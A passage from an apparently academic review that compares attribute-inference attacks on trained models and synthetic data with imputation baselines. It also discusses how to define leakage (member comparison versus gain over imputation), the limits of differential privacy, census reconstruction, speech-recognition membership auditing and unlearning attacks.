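They compared these attacks with two imputers, one using outside data that matched the training data's distribution and one using outside data that did not. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the better of the two attacks in each row. Adult is a smaller and older census dataset.

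| Data and hidden field | Records attacked | Better attack | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, marital status | all | 62.6 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Census19, marital status | 5%, chosen by state | 73.8 | 66.9 | 64.3 |
| Texas-100X, sex | all | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.6 |
| Texas-100X, sex | 10%, chosen by patient status | 69.7 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Adult, marital status | all | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
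| Adult, marital status | 10%, chosen by occupation | 81.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Adult, marital status | 10%, chosen by four fields | 86.8 | 77.9 | 68.7 |

Targeting helps, and the targeted attacks outperformed mismatched imputation by a wide margin, but the results against matching imputation are mixed. The paper's most striking figure, 100% accuracy on Texas-100X, comes from targeting only 1% of the records. When 5% were targeted, accuracy was at most 68%.

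The Census19 result is less impressive than it looks. Kabir and colleagues chose which records to include so that half the people were high earners, half were married, and the correlation between the two rose from 0 in the first state to 0.5 in the last. At a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of high earners are married and three quarters of low earners are single. Guessing "married" for every high earner and "single" for everyone else is then right 75% of the time without querying the model, which is about the same as the targeted attack's 73.8%. A good imputer with matching data should have done as well in those states, so the 66.9% in the table probably reflects a weak imputer or a poor choice of states.

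The correlations in the Adult dataset are natural, which makes it the better test. When the attacker chose targets by occupation, the attack and matching imputation were equally accurate. When the attacker combined four fields, the attack was nine points more accurate. This is the paper's strongest result against the imputation claim, but each imputer selected its own targets, so the accuracies may describe different people. The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, guessing the most common value within the target group.

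An attacker cannot always choose the right groups either. On Census19, the ranking by angle closely matched the groups' true vulnerability, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. On Texas-100X, the correlation was about −0.9, so the order was almost exactly backwards. Kabir and colleagues counted this as a good result because a reversed ranking is still informative. But a real attacker does not know the true values and so could not tell that the ranking needed to be reversed.

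Kabir and colleagues argued that mismatched imputation is the fair comparison because no outsider could obtain data that matches a private training set group by group. This is a reasonable point about the danger to individuals, and it agrees with what Jayaraman and Evans found for attackers with little outside data. But it does not show that the model reveals anything specific to its training records, because Kabir and colleagues compared attacks with imputation, not members with non-members.

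### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

*SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026), a survey of attacks on artificial data released in place of real records, accepts the imputation result for trained models and extends it to released tables, where standard imputation tools work as attacks. It points out that every better imputer is a better attack. One method it tests is TabPFN, a pre-trained network that produces a predictor for a new table in a single pass. A stronger imputer of this kind might also narrow the neuron attack's lead when outside data are scarce.

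Experimenters can also remove imputation from the test. *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, assigned the sensitive values at random. The known fields then carry no information about the hidden one, so any success above chance must come from the published statistics.

Besides a class and a confidence, some models return an explanation of how much each field contributed to a prediction. According to *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex more accurately from explanations than from predictions, across four datasets and four kinds of model. They could infer the attribute from explanations even when it was in neither the model's input nor its training data. In that case the model cannot have memorised the attribute, so the attacker must be relying on other fields that correlate with it.

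Some models do memorise individual values. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, studied a model that predicts a missing field from user-supplied example rows. They gave it copies of a single record, each with a different candidate answer, so that the examples contained no clue to the right one. After they trained the model repeatedly on the same rows, its responses separated members from non-members in 8 of 10 tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67. Under more realistic training, the signal largely vanished. However, they tested for membership and did not try to infer unknown values.

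The clearest counterexample comes from models built to fill in missing data. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, trained networks to fill gaps in the electricity readings of London households. They hid 12 hours of readings at a time, had the network fill them in, and checked whether peaks in its output matched real peaks in consumption, which can reveal when someone is at home. They compared this target network with a twin that had the same design and settings but was trained on other data, which makes it a good imputation baseline. With the SAITS architecture, 78% of the peaks inferred from the target network were real, against 43% for its twin. Two other architectures showed differences of the same size.

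A gap of 35 percentage points is far too large for general patterns of electricity use to explain. But Taleb and colleagues restricted the target data to households on which a membership attack had already succeeded, so the figure describes the most exposed records, not typical ones. Their networks also output the missing readings directly, whereas a classifier outputs only a class and confidence scores.

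## What should count as leakage from a model

A hospital that releases a classifier can harm its patients in two ways. The classifier may expose a patient because that patient's record was in the training data, or it may expose patients in general because anyone who uses it can learn how diabetes relates to age, weight and length of stay. Zhao and colleagues' member comparison counts only the first harm, while Jayaraman and Evans's comparison with imputation counts both.

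### One attack, two measures

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker has a few hundred complete records from another hospital, and imputation from those records gives the right diabetes status for 60% of patients. With access to the classifier, the attacker is right for 74% of members and 74% of non-members.

Advantage = 74 − 74 = 0 points

Gain over imputation = 74 − 60 = 14 points

The classifier leaks nothing by the first measure, because no patient is worse off for having contributed a record, but it leaks a good deal by the second, because the attacker is now right about 14 more patients in every hundred.

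The second measure contains the first. An imputer without the model does equally well on members and non-members, on average, so the gain on members splits into two parts:

Members − imputation = (members − non-members) + (non-members − imputation)

The first bracket is the advantage, and the second is what the model teaches the attacker about the population. The table varies the example.

| Invented case | Members | Non-members | Imputation | Advantage | Gain on members |
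|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside data | 74% | 74% | 60% | 0 | 14 |
| Plenty of outside data | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Little outside data, model memorises | 80% | 74% | 60% | 6 | 20 |
| Plenty of outside data, model memorises | 80% | 74% | 74% | 6 | 6 |

The first two rows have the same classifier and differ only in the attacker's outside data. The second measure therefore depends on the particular attacker as well as the model, while the first does not depend on how well someone else can impute the attribute.

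### The case for comparing members with non-members

As Shokri and colleagues pointed out, a patient who withholds a record avoids the harm of having it exposed, but not the harm of what a model reveals from other people's data. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (Ji, Lipton and Elkan, 2014) similarly separates individual privacy from population privacy. Disclosing that a particular patient has a genetic condition violates individual privacy, while disclosing that members of a family are prone to it might violate population privacy. The paper reserves the word "privacy" for the individual kind, because people cannot easily protect themselves from what others' data reveal.

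Counting population inference as leakage would also mean treating much harmless research as a privacy breach. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, imagined an attacker who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker could then work out Gross's height from a survey of heights in Lithuania, although she took no part in it. Almost any informative publication could expose someone in this way, given the right background fact.

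The advantage is also easier to measure than the gain over imputation. A model's owner needs only some records left out of training to measure the advantage, whereas measuring the gain requires guessing what attackers already know and building a good imputer for them. A poor imputer makes the model appear to leak more than it does, which may have happened in some of Jayaraman and Evans's tests with few outside records.

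Zhao and colleagues wrote that correlations can be a privacy issue if the attacker does not know the distribution of the data, but they put that case outside the scope of their work. Their conclusion that attribute inference is infeasible therefore applies to an attacker who already knows that distribution.

### Cormode's argument about population inference

The opposing view starts from an older definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a release discloses something if it lets people determine a value more accurately than they could without it. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, showed how much can be disclosed in this sense even when the data owner uses differential privacy. He attacked published statistics rather than a trained model.

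The attacker wants to predict a sensitive field, such as marital status, from fields that are easy to observe. Cormode used a naive Bayes classifier, which needs only simple counts, such as how many married people in the data are men. The data owner releases these counts after adding random noise. With five known fields and a privacy parameter ε of 0.5, the noise is typically about 10 per count. This much noise hides whether any one person is in the data but hardly changes a count of 3,000, so the attacker still learns the correlations.

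Cormode tested the attack on 30,718 census-type records and 10,108 responses to a survey of internet users. Accuracy declined only gradually as he added noise, and the attack still worked to some extent at ε = 0.01, far stricter than the values of 0.1 to 1 then in common use. The attacker could also tell which guesses to trust. For marital status, the classifier gave one answer a probability above 0.8 for about a quarter of the people in the census data. Accuracy reached 85% on some high-confidence subsets across the two datasets.

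The classifier was about as accurate for people whose records Cormode had withheld, so by the first measure there was almost no leakage. Cormode replied that an attacker who is confident of someone's private information does not care whether that person contributed to the study. The attack needs only the reasonable assumption that the target resembles the people in the data, not an odd fact like the one about Terry Gross's height.

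Cormode also pointed out that learning such correlations independently can be expensive. An attacker would not run a genetic study costing millions of dollars to learn about one person, but can use the published results for free. This is the best reason for comparing attackers with and without a release, but it applies only when the information is hard to get elsewhere. His own experiments did not test that condition, because he compared the attack with guessing the most common value, not with imputation from another census or survey. We therefore can't determine from them how much an informed attacker would have gained.

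Jayaraman and Evans accepted Cormode's argument on the condition that the population's statistics are already public, in which case they saw no additional risk in releasing the model. If the statistics are not public, they considered an attack that outperforms imputation a legitimate cause for alarm. They added that a person harmed by an inference is harmed equally whether it relies on their own training record or on what the model reveals about the population, but that researchers need the distinction because the remedies differ. A person can avoid the first kind of harm by withholding their data, but only the model's owner can limit the second, by restricting access or changing what the model discloses.

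### Why the choice changes the verdict on defences

Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much one record can influence training. For any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any outcome differs by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a tiny allowance, δ.

Differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage, which is how much the attacker's error rate falls when a patient's record is added to the training data. Suppose the attacker is wrong for 26% of patients when their records are not in the training data. Adding a patient's record can reduce that error rate only to 26% divided by e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 0.1, the attacker is still wrong at least 23.5% of the time, so the advantage is at most 2.5 points. With ε = 1, the limit is much looser, at about 16 points.

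The gain over imputation has no such bound, because a model trained without the patient's record still learns from thousands of others, and differential privacy does not limit how much those records reveal together. In the worked example, the attacker's gain could remain at the full 14 points.

Jayaraman and Evans tested this with ε = 1. On Texas-100X, the noise reduced the model's accuracy on new records from 46% to 30% but did not stop their attack on the model's neurons. For an attacker with 50 outside records, the attack's PPV was 0.46, compared with 0.47 before the defence and 0.24 for imputation. On Census19, the PPV rose from 0.67 to 0.76. They suggested that the noise may accidentally strengthen the link between some neurons and the sensitive value.

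The summary of the Texas-100X result gives an advantage of 0.01 but a gain over imputation of 0.22. These figures describe different attackers, the first with 5,000 outside records and the second with 50. With 5,000 records, the neuron attack did worse than imputation. The experiment therefore shows that differential privacy can leave a large population leak for a poorly informed attacker, but not for a well-informed one.

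Jayaraman and Evans also tested retraining without the most exposed patients as a possible defence. For an attacker with 500 outside records, the neuron attack's PPV on Texas-100X was 0.52 before retraining and 0.54 after, a difference within the margin of error. The removed patients were now non-members, so by the first measure the new model could not leak anything through their participation, but most of them remained exposed.

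Zhao and colleagues argued that if exact attribute inference is infeasible, designers may need to guard only against approximate inference, and could build versions of differential privacy for that purpose with less loss of accuracy. They had in mind applications where membership inference matters little or is even desirable. They also warned that a defence tested only against exact inference might miss approximate leaks.

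Zhao and colleagues did not build such a defence, and their results suggest that one would need careful design. When only one yes-or-no field is hidden, exact and approximate inference are the same task, and their best attack had an advantage of nine points. Testing a defence only on 15 hidden fields, with seven errors allowed, could miss that leak. Even a successful defence of this kind would reduce only the advantage, not the 14 points in the worked example.

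A defence against the second harm has to limit what the model's output reveals about its input, whether or not the input was in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence that operates when someone queries the model and aims to widen the range of sensitive values compatible with the output. If a model would give the same answer for any age between 50 and 70, the answer cannot narrow the age down further. The drawback is that a model whose output varies less with a field also makes less use of that field.

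### How recent studies choose a baseline

The member comparison is still the usual one for trained models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership inference as the primary tool for measuring leakage and as a bound on the success of other attacks. That bound can hold only for leakage about individual training records. In the worked example, the attacker could still gain 14 points over imputation even if membership inference failed completely.

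A similar dispute exists in research on released data. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, considered datasets that an owner anonymises and publishes. In the earlier approach, the evaluator anonymises the data twice, with and without a target person, and runs the same attack on both versions. Francis and Wagner made the baseline stronger by removing only the target from the *original* data and letting the evaluator use any prediction method to guess the missing value.

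Francis and Wagner use an example to show why a strong baseline matters. Suppose 98% of construction workers in a dataset are men, and an attacker guesses "male" for each of them. The attack looks very effective against a 50% baseline, but comparing it with a baseline that accounts for occupation shows that it reveals nothing about any individual. Their baseline imputes the attribute using all the original data except the target's record. No real attacker would have that much data, and they did not intend the baseline to represent one. Because the baseline draws on such complete knowledge of the population, any accuracy an attack achieves above it must come from the target's own record. It therefore tests for the same thing as the member comparison.

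They also measured recall, here the share of people for whom the attacker makes a guess. An attack may be unreliable on average but nearly certain to be right about a few people, and average accuracy hides this. Their method ranks guesses by confidence and combines precision (the same quantity as PPV) and recall into one score. In tests on moderately anonymised data, it flagged over 25% of the attacks as risky when the earlier approach had labelled them safe.

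The US census shows how much can depend on the baseline. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attack on the published tables from the 2010 census could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and re-identify 17%. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied in 2021 that randomly assigning attributes from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. Abowd then published results on inferring race and ethnicity from a person's age, sex and census block, a small geographic area. In 2022 Francis showed that guessing the majority group in each block did even better.

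The bureau's attack had therefore demonstrated no vulnerability by Francis and Wagner's standard. The majority guess may itself be a disclosure by Dalenius's standard, because an outsider would often learn a block's majority from the census tables. In a revised analysis in 2023, the bureau set aside everyone in the majority group of their block and compared its attack on the rest with random guesses. The attack could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 of about 309 million people.

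In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) used a realistic imputer as the baseline for synthetic data. They studied three methods that make each synthetic record by blending a real record's neighbours, sometimes with the record itself. For every column, they trained one simple predictor on the synthetic records and another on real records that the method had not used. They then counted the columns in which the predictor trained on synthetic records did better at predicting values for the people whose records had been used to make them.

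| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| AIDS trial | 100% | 88% | 28% |
| California housing | 89% | 78% | 0% |

Artificial records should not predict a person's data better than genuine records from the same population unless they retain information from that person's record or its close neighbours, so the results for SMOTE and Avatar are good evidence of leakage beyond imputation. The percentages do not measure how large the leaks are, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Simulant's 70% is only seven of ten columns, which could easily be chance.

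For time-series models, Taleb and colleagues isolated the effect of training on someone's data in another way, by comparing the model with a twin model trained on other households. Testing both models on the same household avoids the risk that members are easier to predict than non-members. They also found that membership scores predicted attribute leakage. Choosing the quarter of households with the strongest membership signal raised the share of inferred peaks that were real by 10 to 15 percentage points, even in parts of the record the attacker had not seen.

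### Whole users and deleted records

All these comparisons treat one record, or one household's series, as the thing to protect. But a person may have contributed hundreds of records, and an attacker may see more than one version of a model. Minhui Xue co-authored a study of each situation.

In *The Audio Auditor* (2021), Miao, Xue and colleagues, including Zhao and Kaafar, tested whether a speech recognition system had been trained on a particular person's voice. A user counts as a member if any of their recordings was in the training data, even if the auditor has only other recordings of them. The auditor sees only the system's transcription, without a confidence score.

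Like Shokri and colleagues, Miao and colleagues used imitation models. They trained a classifier on how those models transcribed speech from members and non-members. The classifier used the similarity between the correct text and the transcription, the missing and extra characters, the length of the recording and the speed of speech. Including the missing and extra characters raised accuracy from 61% to 79%. Nine recordings per user were enough for about 75% accuracy. In a trial on Apple's Siri, accuracy exceeded 80%.

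What counts as leakage also depends on whether the unit is a single recording or a user. An auditor checking whether a model was trained on a user's data can use new recordings that resemble the training recordings as evidence, so the auditor does not need to tell a training record from a similar one, as an attribute attacker does. A differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 for single recordings weakens to ε = 5 for a user with 50 recordings, which raises the permitted change in probabilities from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 148.

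Membership inference can also help people by revealing that a company used their recordings without consent. Zhao and colleagues cited the Audio Auditor as a case where membership inference may be desirable when arguing for defences that target only approximate attribute inference.

When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's influence from its model, a process called machine unlearning. An attacker who has the model from before and after the deletion can compare the two. Because the deleted record caused much of the difference, the comparison can reveal what was in it. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), Hongsheng Hu and colleagues used such comparisons to recover information about both the features and the class of deleted records. Their attacks worked against exact and approximate unlearning.

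A member comparison on the updated model alone would miss this leak, since the person is no longer a member. The deletion request creates the exposure by giving the attacker a second model that differs from the first mainly in that person's data. Hu and colleagues identified three defences that reduce the leakage, but each made the updated model less useful.
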